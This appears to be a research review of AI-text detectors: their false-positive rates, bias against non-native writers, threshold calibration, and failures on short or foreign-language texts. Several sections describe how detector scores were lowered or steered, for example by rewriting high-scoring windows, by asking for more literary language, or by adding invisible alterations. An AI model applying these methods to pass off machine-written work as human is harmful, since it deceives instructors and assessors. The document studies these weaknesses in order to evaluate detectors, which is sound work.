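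Very slight AI polishing raised the flag rates sharply. GLTR, an older free detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. In one of the paper's examples, such edits were almost all to punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of one word. After extremely minor edits by a small version of Llama 2, Pangram's flag rate rose from 0% to 43% and GPTZero's from 7.5% to 65%.

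Further polishing often made little difference to how many texts were flagged. RoBERTa-large, another free detector, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts after an instruction to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% after an instruction to change 75%. Because RoBERTa-large flagged only 8% of unpolished texts, a flag from it is some evidence that a model edited the text, but almost no evidence of how much the model changed.

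Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold to maximize its accuracy on the untouched texts and 300 fully AI-generated ones. This put GPTZero's threshold at 3% and Pangram's at 1%. Few instructors would make an accusation over scores that low, so these flag rates are higher than most students would face. The models also followed their instructions loosely. By one measure of word overlap, GPT-4o's versions differed from the originals by 21% when it was told to change 10% of the words, and by 42% when it was told to change 75%. The actual range of editing was narrower than the instructions called for, which could explain some of the similarity in flag rates.

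The choice of editing tool can matter more than the amount of editing. In Saha and Feizi's test, the detectors flagged an average of 45% of texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the other models. For *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025), Pratama had two models improve human-written abstracts. GPTZero gave the Gemini 2.0 Pro versions an average AI probability of 56% and the ChatGPT o1 versions 20%. Two students who ask for the same help could therefore get very different scores if they use different chatbots.

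Acting only on high-confidence flags would spare many writers who used AI to polish their work. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment by Wang and colleagues on human-written letters. Before polishing, 97% to 100% of the letters were classified as human. After ChatGPT polished them, 75% to 85% were classified as AI-generated, but only 15% to 25% with high confidence.

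Error rates measured on English texts may not hold in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles as AI-generated, while ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, flagged 38%. After the models Mistral and Gemma-3 lightly polished the human-written articles, Originality.ai flagged 88% of them.

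### Writers working in a second language

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that detectors treat some writers unfairly, though it covers only the products of that time. It tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. At that average rate, a flag on such a writer's essay would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, even if the detector caught every AI essay.

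The same detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups differed in age and assignment as well as language, so the comparison alone does not prove that language caused the gap. But Liang and colleagues found that the essays flagged by all seven detectors had lower perplexity than the rest, which is consistent with limited vocabulary triggering the flags.

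To test whether word choice explained the scores, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the vocabulary in the same TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%. This is better evidence that word choice drove the scores, because the subject and original author of each essay stayed the same. The new rates are not ordinary false-positive rates, since ChatGPT had edited every essay. If AI-edited text counts as AI text, the detectors missed 88.4% of the edited TOEFL essays after flagging most of the human-written originals.

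Jiang and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result at ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. They trained their own detectors for ChatGPT essays on a large collection of GRE essays, using linguistic features and perplexity. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and the study found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native speakers.

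Both results can be true because the detectors were trained on different writing. Liang and colleagues applied existing products to essays that may have differed greatly from the products' training data. Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on essays from the same exam. A detector trained on many plain essays by non-native speakers, all correctly labeled as human, can learn not to treat plain vocabulary as a sign of AI.

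Exams are also an easier setting for detectors. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that everyone answers a known question in a fixed time under supervision, and that the testing organisation already has thousands of genuine answers. Hao, who co-wrote the GRE study, criticises Liang and colleagues' 2023 study for its small sample and opposes using it to justify a ban on detectors, but also warns that error rates may differ between groups. Together, the 2023 and GRE studies show that detectors can be badly biased but need not be. Neither gives the error rate of a product that a university uses today.

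More recent evidence on commercial products is reassuring. In the master's admissions data, Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged applicants more often if they had taken an English-language test. Turnitin's own evaluation found no significant bias against English-language learners in documents that met the detector's minimum length. The admissions study carries more weight because its authors do not sell the detector and it used essays that real applicants had submitted.

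### Applying a test result to a disputed essay

Researchers testing a detector know who wrote each text, so they can count its errors. An instructor who applies the measured error rate to an essay of disputed origin has to assume that the essay resembles the test texts. Even if it does, the rate describes only how often the detector is wrong on such texts and cannot show whether it is wrong about this essay.

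New language models can produce text unlike the text a detector was trained on. Hao collected answers to two GRE questions from seven OpenAI models and trained a separate detector on each model's essays. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and similar models worked well on one another's essays but generally struggled with essays by o4-mini and GPT-5. Training one detector on essays from all seven models solved the problem. A published detection rate can therefore go out of date when a new model appears and become valid again after the detector is retrained. Epoch AI's results suggest that, as of June 2026, Pangram and GPTZero had kept up with new models on plainly prompted text.

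Writers also adapt to detectors, which a fixed collection of texts cannot capture. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admissions essays, and the most successful detector caught all of them. After one more prompt, asking for more literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. Honest writers may adapt too. Liang and colleagues warn that non-native speakers might use AI to enrich their vocabulary so that detectors do not flag their own work as machine-written. Students who expect a detector to check their essays have a reason to care about the score that the bloggers, novelists and reviewers whose old texts fill the test collections did not have.

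## How calibration and thresholds change what a score means

"Calibration" can mean two things. Probability calibration adjusts the displayed percentages so that, for example, a language model wrote 70% of the texts that score 70%. Threshold calibration leaves the scores unchanged and sets the cut-off at which the detector flags a chosen share of human texts, such as 1%. A company can call its detector calibrated after doing only one of these, so an instructor needs to know which one the company means.

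### Good ranking, wrong percentages

Imagine a detector that displays only three scores. A university runs it on 1,000 essays by people and 1,000 by language models:

| Displayed score | Human essays | AI essays | AI share if half of all essays are AI-written | AI share if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 900 | 50 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 90 | 150 | 63% | 16% |
| 80% | 10 | 800 | 99% | 90% |

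This detector ranks essays well. A random AI essay outscores a random human one about 96% of the time, counting ties as half. But its percentages are wrong. In the balanced test, a model wrote only 5% of the essays that scored 60%.

The company could relabel the three scores as 5%, 63% and 99%, which would make the percentages right for this test without changing the order of the essays. Calibrated percentages are right only when the share of AI-written essays matches that in the collection used to calibrate them, so these would be wrong again in a class where 10% of essays are AI-written. In that class, a model would have written only 16% of the essays labelled 63%.

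A false-positive rate is calculated from human essays alone, so it does not depend on the base rate. With the threshold at 80%, the detector flags 10 of the 1,000 human essays, or 1%, and the rate stays at 1% in any class whose human essays resemble the ones in the test. The share of flags that are wrong still depends on the base rate.

Researchers often report only a detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks texts. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, object that the AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that no university could accept. It also does not account for the need to fix a threshold before the texts arrive. Their measure favours detection at low false-positive rates and penalises detectors whose false-positive rate varies between settings.

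Pangram 4's scores separate AI proofs from human writing well, but its default labels miss most of those proofs. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) removed proofs from mathematics papers and had five leading language models write replacements. When Pangram was given the papers' source code, its own labels caught 36% of the AI proofs. A new threshold on Pangram's score, set to target a false-positive rate of 0.1%, caught 88%. This makes Pangram look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same 3,000 human passages they used for testing, and 0.1% of 3,000 is only three passages. Still, most of the proofs that Pangram's labels missed scored higher than nearly all the human writing.

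### Setting a threshold from human texts

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, describe how they set a threshold with a 1% target. IdeaLens is an unusual detector that reads an outline of a document and estimates whether its ideas, as opposed to its wording, came from AI. The procedure works for any detector that produces a score:

1. The team set aside 80,000 web documents labelled as human-written, 10,000 from each of eight formats such as news articles, personal blogs and academic writing. It used none of them for training.
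2. It ran the finished detector on all 80,000.
3. It sorted the scores. A 1% target allows 800 false positives, so the threshold goes where only the 800 highest-scoring documents are above it.
4. It froze that threshold and applied it to new texts.

None of these steps uses AI-written text, so the team had to measure afterwards how much AI text the detector caught at the chosen threshold.

For IdeaLens, the threshold was a displayed AI probability of 86.3%. The team also trained ProseLens on the same documents and labels, but gave it the full text instead of an outline. With the same 80,000 documents and the same 1% target for false positives, its threshold was 39.5%. ProseLens would therefore flag a document that scored 60%, while IdeaLens would not.

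The "human" labels came from an earlier version of Pangram, so the 1% target is only as accurate as those labels. The 80,000 documents excluded any human writing that Pangram had mistaken for AI and included, as human, any AI writing it had missed. As a check, the team ran both detectors on about 10,000 web pages from 2019, and neither flagged more than a handful.

A threshold set from a small sample of human texts is unreliable. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) repeatedly simulated setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, using samples of different sizes. With 100 human texts, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to between 0.5% and 1.8%. With fewer than 99 texts, their method cannot set a 1% threshold. A department that tests a detector on a few dozen old essays therefore cannot establish that the detector's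 false-positive rate is 1%.

Besides a yes or no, the sorted human scores can give an instructor a measure of how unusual a new text's score is for human writing. Janga and Zhan count how many of the *m* human texts score at least as high as the new one, add 1, and divide by *m* + 1. If 7 of 999 human essays score as high as the disputed essay, the result is 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8%. This is not the probability that a person wrote the essay.

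### Two rules for choosing a threshold

Some researchers choose the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This gives a one-percentage-point rise in false accusations the same weight as an equal rise in missed AI text. Another option is to set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the threshold that catches the most AI text within that limit.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, compared the two rules on short social-media posts about disasters, where a false positive could mean ignoring a real call for help. They collected 3,000 human posts and made three further versions of each: one with AI proofreading, one that a model wrote from the same facts, and an emotional rewrite of the model's version. The first two versions counted as human and the other two as AI. They retrained part of OSM-Det, a detector for social media, and set its thresholds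 on posts about other disasters. The results on the 12,000 test posts were:

| Rule for the threshold | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between the two rates | 57.8% | 14.1% | 4 |
| False positives capped at 5% | 28.1% | 1.7% | 17 |
| False positives capped at 1% | 15.6% | 0.3% | about 50 |

With the same detector and the same scores, a flag had an evidential weight of 4 under one rule and about 50 under another with a stricter cap, but the stricter cap made the detector miss 84% of the AI posts. These detection rates may also be too high for other collections, because the detector relied partly on formatting. In a related test, removing links, hashtags, user mentions and dashes cut the AUROC from 73% to 59%.

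Maximising the difference between true and false positive rates can produce a very poor threshold when a detector barely separates the two groups. The difference is then close to zero at every threshold, so the location of the maximum depends on chance variation in the calibration sample. When Zhou and Zhan asked a version of Llama to judge the posts, this rule gave a threshold that flagged 99.7% of AI posts and 99.8% of human ones. Capping false positives at 5% brought them down to 1.4%, but the model then caught only 0.8% of AI posts.

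Maximising accuracy on equal numbers of human and AI texts gives the same rule. A university that wants to limit false accusations therefore has no reason to copy the very low thresholds from Saha and Feizi's polishing experiment.

### Shorter texts

A false-positive rate applies to texts like the ones used to set the threshold, and a new text can easily differ in length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds on 200-token passages (roughly 150 words), targeting a 5% false-positive rate, then applied the same thresholds to 10-token passages. Binoculars, a free detector that compares how predictable two related language models find a text, wrongly flagged 29% of the short human passages. A simpler detector, which averages the log-probability of each token according to GPT-2, flagged only 1%.

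Both detectors average a number over all the tokens in a passage, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, more of the short passages will land above the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan derive the false-positive rate at length *n* for a threshold set at length *n₀*:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

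Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that gives the target rate at the original length, about 2.33 for a target of 1%. A 1% rate becomes 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter. For Binoculars, with its 5% target, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, but the measured rate was 29%. A normal distribution fitted to the actual scores also predicts 29%, so the spread of the scores probably grew less at short lengths than the formula assumes.

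The GPT-2 detector behaved differently because its typical human score changed with text length. The average log-probability of human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, so short passages looked less predictable and therefore more human. The old threshold was now too strict for AI text as well. An instructor cannot know whether a short text makes false positives more or less likely without testing the particular detector.

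Training can also make a detector's score depend on a passage's length. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), Ozaman trained a detector on Kazakh texts in which the AI passages tended to be shorter than the human ones. At the default threshold of 50%, it flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. Ozaman attributes the increase partly to the detector learning to treat shortness as a sign of AI.

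### Length-specific thresholds and abstention

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, using human texts of that length. When Janga and Zhan did this, the average false-positive rate was 5% at every length they tested, as intended, but flags on short passages were still weak evidence. At 10 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of AI passages, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The GPT-2 detector flagged 3.7% of AI passages and 4.8% of human ones, so its flags were very slight evidence of human authorship.

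Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. For each length, they estimate the share of AI text the detector catches at the correct threshold. If even the upper end of that estimate is below a chosen minimum, the software returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every passage of that length. Because the rule depends only on length, it does not change the false-positive rate of the remaining verdicts. With a minimum detection rate of 80%, every detector abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. They estimate that the GPT-2 detector would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

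These were free detectors that use a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples, and trained detectors can do much better. The ones Huang and colleagues trained still caught more than 80% of AI proofs under 100 words at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. The reason for abstaining is the same for both kinds. Turnitin's 300-word minimum and Pangram 3.1's 75-word minimum are simple forms of abstention, but an instructor can't tell from either limit how much AI text the detector catches just above it.

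### Other genres and languages

A threshold can give the intended false-positive rate across a mixture of texts but the wrong rate for each kind of text in it. On 50-token passages, the GPT-2 detector's threshold gave the intended 5% across a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, but it flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the human news passages. A university that set one threshold using essays from every department could falsely flag its historians and chemists at rates that differ just as much.

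The false-positive rates of IdeaLens and ProseLens also varied outside their calibration documents. Across 19 collections of human text, the rates averaged 0.6% and 0.7%, below the 1% target. On the English part of DetectRL-X, a public test collection that includes academic, news and fiction texts, they were 4.8% and 11.3%. Nearly all these errors involved texts of fewer than 500 words, while every calibration document had at least 500. Length alone cannot explain the errors, because short texts in most of the other collections caused few.

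Setting a separate threshold for each genre can increase false positives if the genres are too broad. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave each of their eight web formats its own 1% threshold, false positives on 504 expert reviews of research ideas rose from 2.6% to 12.1%. Human texts that share a format label with the disputed text may be too different from it to set its threshold.

A change of language can do even more damage. Ozaman ran five free English-trained detectors on human-written Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT, and one detector flagged 81.4% of them as AI. Ozaman then reset all five thresholds on human Kazakh text, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, and no detector caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. The new thresholds prevented most of the false accusations, but no threshold can help a detector whose scores do not separate human text from AI text.

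The detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did separate them. An AI passage from a familiar model outscored a human passage 99.8% of the time, and the 7.6% false-positive rate came from the default threshold. Ozaman reset that threshold using 391 human passages kept out of training:

| Passages the detector flagged | Threshold at 50% | Recalibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages | 7.6% | 0.8% |
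| AI passages from the four models in its training data | 100% | 98.8% |
| AI passages from KazLLM, a Kazakh-built model outside the training data | 85.9% | 47.1% |

Recalibration barely changed the detection of familiar models but cut the detection of KazLLM by more than half. Ozaman repeated the comparison on the 391 human passages and on AI passages about the same topics, testing each topic with a threshold fitted to the other topics. False positives fell from 9.5% to 1.3% and KazLLM detection fell from 77.8% to 33.3%, though only 27 passages came from KazLLM. An overall detection rate can hide such a gap, so a recalibrated detector may be much more likely to give a low score to text from one model than to text from another.

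The 0.8% is uncertain. A threshold set to meet a 1% target on 391 passages depends on about four of the highest-scoring ones, and Ozaman's 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.1% to 3.7%. Ozaman mentions a company that markets Kazakh AI detection with false positives "reduced to 1%", and argues that such a claim means little without a separate sample of local human writing.

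### Scores that crowd near 0 and 100%

Many detectors convert an unbounded raw score to a number between 0 and 1 as their last step. The raw score is usually the natural logarithm of the displayed odds. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 and a raw score of 3.9, while 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 and a raw score of 6.9. These raw scores are about as far apart as those for 50% and 95%. Training on texts labelled only "human" or "AI" rewards extreme scores, so most texts end up close to 0 or 100%, which engineers call saturation.

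When a detector's scores saturate, the useful threshold can be much closer to 100% than most readers would expect. Before retraining OSM-Det, Zhou and Zhan had to set its threshold at 99.72% to keep false positives on the calibration posts to 5%. On the test posts, 31% of the human posts and 29% of the AI posts scored between 50% and that threshold, so a score in this range, such as 98%, was no evidence of AI authorship. Among human posts, 6.7% scored above the threshold, compared with 10.4% of AI posts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Software that rounds to whole numbers would show both 99.6% and 99.99% as 100%, hiding the fact that only the second is above the threshold.

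Crowding also makes a strict threshold unreliable. Ozaman trained one version of the Kazakh detector three times, changing only the random seed. The highest-scoring human passages fell in the same narrow band just below 100% as the AI passages, so small shifts in scores had a large effect on detection at the 1% target, which ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%. Averaging the scores from the three runs gave a steadier result. Saturation would also explain why GPTZero's false-positive rate in the Chicago audit did not change between thresholds of 10% and 90%.

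Scores in the middle have a different weakness, which is that few texts receive them. Huang and colleagues compared the scores of their text-based detector with the actual share of AI passages, giving human and AI texts equal weight:

| Displayed score | AI share, papers like the training data | AI share, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| 35–50% | 48% | 7% |
| 50–65% | 81% | 11% |
| 65–80% | 86% | 20% |
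| 80–95% | 60% | 43% |
| 95–100% | 99% | 99% |

On papers like the detector's training data, texts that scored 80–95% were less likely to be AI-written than texts that scored 65–80%. On other collections, a score of 80–95% was slight evidence of human authorship, because fewer than half of the texts with that score were AI-written. Scores of 95% or more meant almost the same thing for both groups, with a likelihood ratio of about 110 on the other collections.

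A good overall calibration figure can hide large errors in some score ranges. On the unfamiliar texts, the average gap between the displayed score and the true AI share was 4.3 percentage points, but the gap was at least 45 points in every range from 50% to 95%. The average could be that low only because fewer than one text in ten scored in those ranges. A company could truthfully report the small average even though a score of 75% was off by more than 50 points.

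A result close to a threshold may change if the detector is run again. IdeaLens uses a language model to write its outlines, and the outlines vary from one attempt to the next. Over five attempts, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but only 52.5% of documents near the threshold. Detectors that analyze the text directly may not vary like this, but a user can check by submitting the same document twice.

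### What a percentage needs beside it

Before an instructor can interpret a percentage, the report or the company's documentation has to supply several other facts:

- what the number measures, what counts as "AI-written", and which version of the detector produced it;
- the threshold, who chose it and by what rule, and whether they fixed it before seeing the disputed text;
- the false-positive and true-positive rates at that threshold, with the number of texts behind them and a margin of error;
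- the length, language, genre and writers of those texts, and the models that wrote the AI ones;
- the share of AI texts in the calibration collection, if the company presents the percentage as a probability.

Ozaman recommends publishing the false-positive rate with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the threshold, and reporting each score with the error rate for texts of that length. For a saturated detector, the score also needs to be reported to enough decimal places to show where it falls among the scores of human-written texts.

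For example, a report might state that a 900-word English essay scored 99.6%, and that 14 of 2,000 essays by earlier students on similar assignments and 1,300 of 2,000 AI essays scored at least as high. An instructor could then work out that a score at least that high is about 93 times as common among the AI essays, and check whether the disputed essay resembles the ones in the test.

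## Experiments that moved scores to chosen values

Steering a document means changing it to give it a detection score chosen in advance. This is harder than evading a detector, where any low score will do. A document meant to score 30% has missed its target if it scores 5%. *STYLESHIELD* (Zheng, 2026) reports a steering experiment called RateAudit.

### Six scores for the same documents

Zheng took 50 AI-written Chinese documents of 8,000 to 12,000 characters each and scored them with a research detector. The detector scored each document in windows, 23 on average, and the document score was their length-weighted average. The originals averaged 98.7%. Software then rewrote parts of each document to bring its score close to a target, and Zheng repeated this for six targets:

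| Target | Average score reached | Share of text rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 88.7% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 75.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 66.1% |
| 40% | 40.8% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 48.6% |
| 60% | 60.7% | 37.1% |

The average scores were all within 1.3 points of their targets. Software produced the wording both before and after the score fell from 98.7% to 30.5%, so the documents were still entirely machine-written. An instructor who read 30.5% as the share of the text that AI wrote would be wrong by almost 70 points, and one who read it as the probability that AI wrote the document would wrongly conclude that a person had probably written it.

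Reaching a low target took a lot of rewriting. Zheng writes that RateAudit leaves most of each document untouched, but by the published figures this is true only for the 50% and 60% targets. Zheng also says that most documents contain just a few high-scoring windows and that rewriting those is enough, but nearly every window in these 50 documents scored high. Their average score was 98.7%, so no more than 2.6% of the text can have scored below 50%.

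### What a steered 30% is made of

Under the averaging formula, a document can score around 30% even when none of its windows scores close to that. For example, if seven of a document's 23 equal-length windows still score 98.7% and the other sixteen now score 1%, the average is (7 × 98.7 + 16 × 1) ÷ 23, or 30.7%.

The same arithmetic explains most of RateAudit's accuracy. Each of the 23 windows accounts for about four points of the average. If rewriting a window can lower its score from nearly 100% to nearly zero, rewriting the right number of windows will always bring the document within about two points of any target.

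A steered document therefore looks like the patchwork essay described earlier, with a few windows near 100% and the rest near zero. An instructor who checked the individual windows, normally a sensible precaution, could reasonably conclude that a student wrote about two-thirds of it and pasted in the rest. In RateAudit, however, the low-scoring windows were also machine-generated text, which the software had rewritten.

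### Figures that do not quite add up

At the 30% target, the software left 33.9% of the text untouched. If that text kept its original average score of 98.7%, it contributed 33.5 points to the document score (0.339 × 98.7). That is more than the 30.5% Zheng reports for the whole document, even before counting the rewritten text. In a separate test on short passages, text the software had rewritten averaged 7.2% on the same detector. At that level, the rewritten two-thirds would add almost 5 points and bring the document to about 38%.

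The same problem occurs at all six targets, where the untouched text alone should contribute 0.5 to 3 points more than the entire reported score.

Differences between windows cannot explain the gap at 30%. Even if every passage that the software rewrote had originally scored 100%, the untouched third would have had to average 96.2% for the document to start at 98.7%, and it would still contribute 32.6 points. The figures in that row could be consistent if rewriting made the passages more than 10% longer, because the untouched text would then be a smaller part of the finished document. Zheng does not give the lengths of the rewritten passages or mention the discrepancy.

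The three-point gap is small compared with a fall of 68 points, so the documents' scores almost certainly did drop substantially. But the gap is larger than RateAudit's reported error of at most 1.3 points, so the claim of precise control is less well supported than the claim of a large fall.

### How far the result extends

RateAudit used one research detector, and Zheng had trained the rewriting software partly against that same detector, which makes steering easier. After rewriting, at least 99% of 1,000 short passages also scored below 50% on each of three research detectors that had not been used in training. But Zheng did not report steering whole documents on those three detectors and did not test any commercial product. A document that scores 30% on one detector may score differently on another, because the two may disagree about the passages that were not rewritten.

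Zheng assumes that deployed detectors average the scores of a document's windows. For both the steered document and the patchwork essay, counting the high-scoring windows would give about 30%, but taking the median or the maximum would not. Turnitin's sentence count resembles the counting rule, but Turnitin takes the surrounding text into account, so rewriting a passage might change the scores of neighboring sentences.

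All six targets were also well below the starting score. The experiment supports the claim that software can lower a high score to a chosen value, but Zheng makes the broader claim that software can shift scores to arbitrary values. Zheng concludes that such percentages "carry no diagnostic weight", but RateAudit included no human-written documents, so it could not measure how often honest work receives the same scores.

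The rewriting reduced the quality of the text. Four native Chinese speakers rated 100 rewritten short passages on a five-point scale. At the milder of two strengths, the passages averaged 4.08 for keeping the content and 4.02 for fluency, so the raters noticed some loss even there. At that strength, about 80% of passages in the main test scored below 50% on the detector used in training, compared with 94.6% at the stronger one. RateAudit could also rewrite more strongly than either version the raters saw, and nobody rated the long documents, where a reader might notice the style changing between passages.

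The rewritten passages had a perplexity of about 21, well above the 16.5 that Zheng measured for human passages, so they were not statistically typical of human writing either. Zheng regards the higher perplexity as desirable because detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine text. But a detector trained on such passages might learn to recognise the higher perplexity as a sign of machine rewriting.

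### A commercial detector, and scores pushed upward

Rewriting can also lower a commercial detector's scores. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) report in *Who Can You Hide Behind?* that the average score from QuillBot's detector fell from 67.9% to 11.2% after a language model rewrote 991 AI-generated answers. The team did not try to steer scores to a chosen value, and 96 of the scores rose. The rewrites were typically about four times as long as the originals, and the team did not measure whether they kept the meaning. Other commercial detectors may respond differently, and Pangram's results varied greatly between the two humanizers discussed earlier.

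Altering human text can raise its AI-detection score, at least on research detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human documents and then altered those documents. Depending on the detector and the alteration, the share flagged ranged from zero to 98% in one collection and reached 100% in another. The largest increases came from changes invisible to a reader, and cleaning the text before scoring reversed them. Misspellings and other small slips barely affected the rate. Paraphrasing software, whose changes cleaning cannot undo, raised it to 14% for the free detector Binoculars.

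Sadasivan and colleagues got human text misclassified as AI by a different kind of detector, one that looks for a watermark, a hidden signal that a model's maker builds into its output. Like Shill and Nandi, they pushed texts towards an "AI" verdict rather than a chosen percentage. Neither study tested whether someone could set an honest student's GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin score to, say, 60%.

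### A score that moved while the text stayed the same

RateAudit changed the documents' wording, so a defender of detectors could say the score was right to change too. That defense doesn't apply to the experiment in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026), which used a different kind of score and kept every character of the text fixed.

The score they tested comes from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. It is meant for people who write with a language model openly, where the question is how much of the result is theirs. Calculating it requires the finished text and a record of the prompt, the instructions and material that the person gave the model. A language model then measures how surprising the text is with and without that prompt:

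human contribution = 1 − (surprise with the prompt ÷ surprise without the prompt)

A text's surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens. If a text has 100 units of surprise on its own and 40 once the model has seen the prompt, the score is 60%. The reasoning is that if a prompt makes the text easy to predict, it must have supplied much of the text's information.

The score had passed reasonable checks. It agreed with 96% of human judgments about which of two texts contained more human contribution. When Amin and colleagues recalculated it for 30 news items with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell in the expected order:

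| What the prompt supplied | Average human-contribution score |
|---|---|
| A complete draft to polish | 85% |
| A summary | 71% |
| A title | 54% |
| A subject | 49% |

Amin and colleagues then added a line of eight random codes to the end of each of a set of AI-generated news articles. They scored each article twice, once with a recorded prompt that contained the same codes and once with a prompt that did not. Including the codes in the prompt raised the same article's score by 32 to 51 points on average, depending on the language model. The score rose in all 2,100 combinations of seven models and 300 articles. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 17% to 68%, which changes the result from mostly machine-written to mostly human.

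The size of the jump follows from how the contribution score is calculated. Like a document score, it is a weighted average over parts of the text, but it weights each part by its surprise instead of its length. Random codes are very hard to predict, so a few of them can weigh as much as whole paragraphs. Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with 400 units of surprise and a score of 40%, followed by codes with 100 units and a score of 95%. The codes make up a fifth of the surprise, so the combined score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 95, or 51%. In the Llama articles, eight codes accounted for about half of the surprise in roughly 200 words.

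Part of the increase came from the prompt showing what kind of codes to expect, since a prompt with different codes of the same form also produced some of it. The remaining 16 to 29 points depended on copying, because they appeared only when the codes in the prompt exactly matched those in the text.

The problem also appeared when the models worked the codes into their articles themselves. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt and 15% when it had the request without the codes. A company that logs everything sent to its model and an instructor who sees only what the student typed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

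Adding the line of codes did not raise every score. For three of the seven models, an article with the line scored lower than the same article without it, even when the prompt contained the codes. The line also had almost no effect on a polished human draft, which already scored about as high as the codes did. Less conspicuous changes had little effect. Asking for a couple of particular words in the text raised the score by about 3 points. The codes test what the score measures, but a student who handed in an essay with eight of them at the end would attract attention.

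### The invariance test

A valid measure should not move when the thing it measures has not. Amin and colleagues turn this principle into a test. Let *h* be the full history of how a text came about and *c(h)* the contribution that the score is supposed to measure. A change Π to that history is "null" if

c(Π(h)) = c(h)

meaning that the contribution is the same before and after. If a score moves substantially under a null change, it is not a valid measure of that contribution. The definition sets no number for "substantially", but a third to half of the whole scale is substantial by any standard.

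The earlier checks could not have exposed the problem, because a person who supplies a full draft gives the model both more information and more of the substance than one who supplies a title. A score that tracks either one will put the four kinds of prompt in the right order. To find out which one a score tracks, researchers have to add information without adding substance, as the random codes do.

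One objection is that the codes are information the person supplied, so the person deserves credit for them. Amin and colleagues accept the premise but point out that a person would then earn the most credit by supplying unpredictable strings for the model to repeat, even if the strings are irrelevant to the article. They also accept that a change is null only relative to a purpose. An identification code adds nothing to a news story but may be the whole point of a laboratory protocol. Someone must therefore state what the score is supposed to measure before the test can begin.

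*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a theory of educational testing in which validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The same score can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

The principle from Amin and colleagues applies to RateAudit, although they did not test AI detectors. If a document score is supposed to measure how much of a text a machine wrote, Zheng's rewriting was a null change, because a machine wrote all of the text both before and after, and the fall from 98.7% to 30.5% fails the test badly. If the score is supposed to measure how closely the wording resembles typical AI writing, the rewriting changed what it measures, and the fall may be accurate. Pangram defines its percentage in this second way, but a misconduct case depends on who or what wrote the text.

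The score changes in Shill and Nandi's experiment are harder to defend, because the invisible alterations changed neither the author nor the words a reader sees. Detectors that flagged nearly all the altered human documents fail whether their scores are meant to reflect authorship or wording, unless they clean the text first.

*ARB* (2026), a collection of matched human and AI texts for testing detectors, measures how well scores separate the two groups. *ARB* states that good separation does not establish that a detector identifies authorship, intent, originality or the amount of AI assistance.

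### What the record cannot reveal

Even if the contribution score were fixed to ignore random codes, a deeper problem would remain, because the record does not show who worked out the claims. Amin and colleagues compare two people whose recorded prompts and final texts are identical. One worked out the claims and asked a model to polish them, while the other pasted in both the claims and the prompt from an earlier session with a model.

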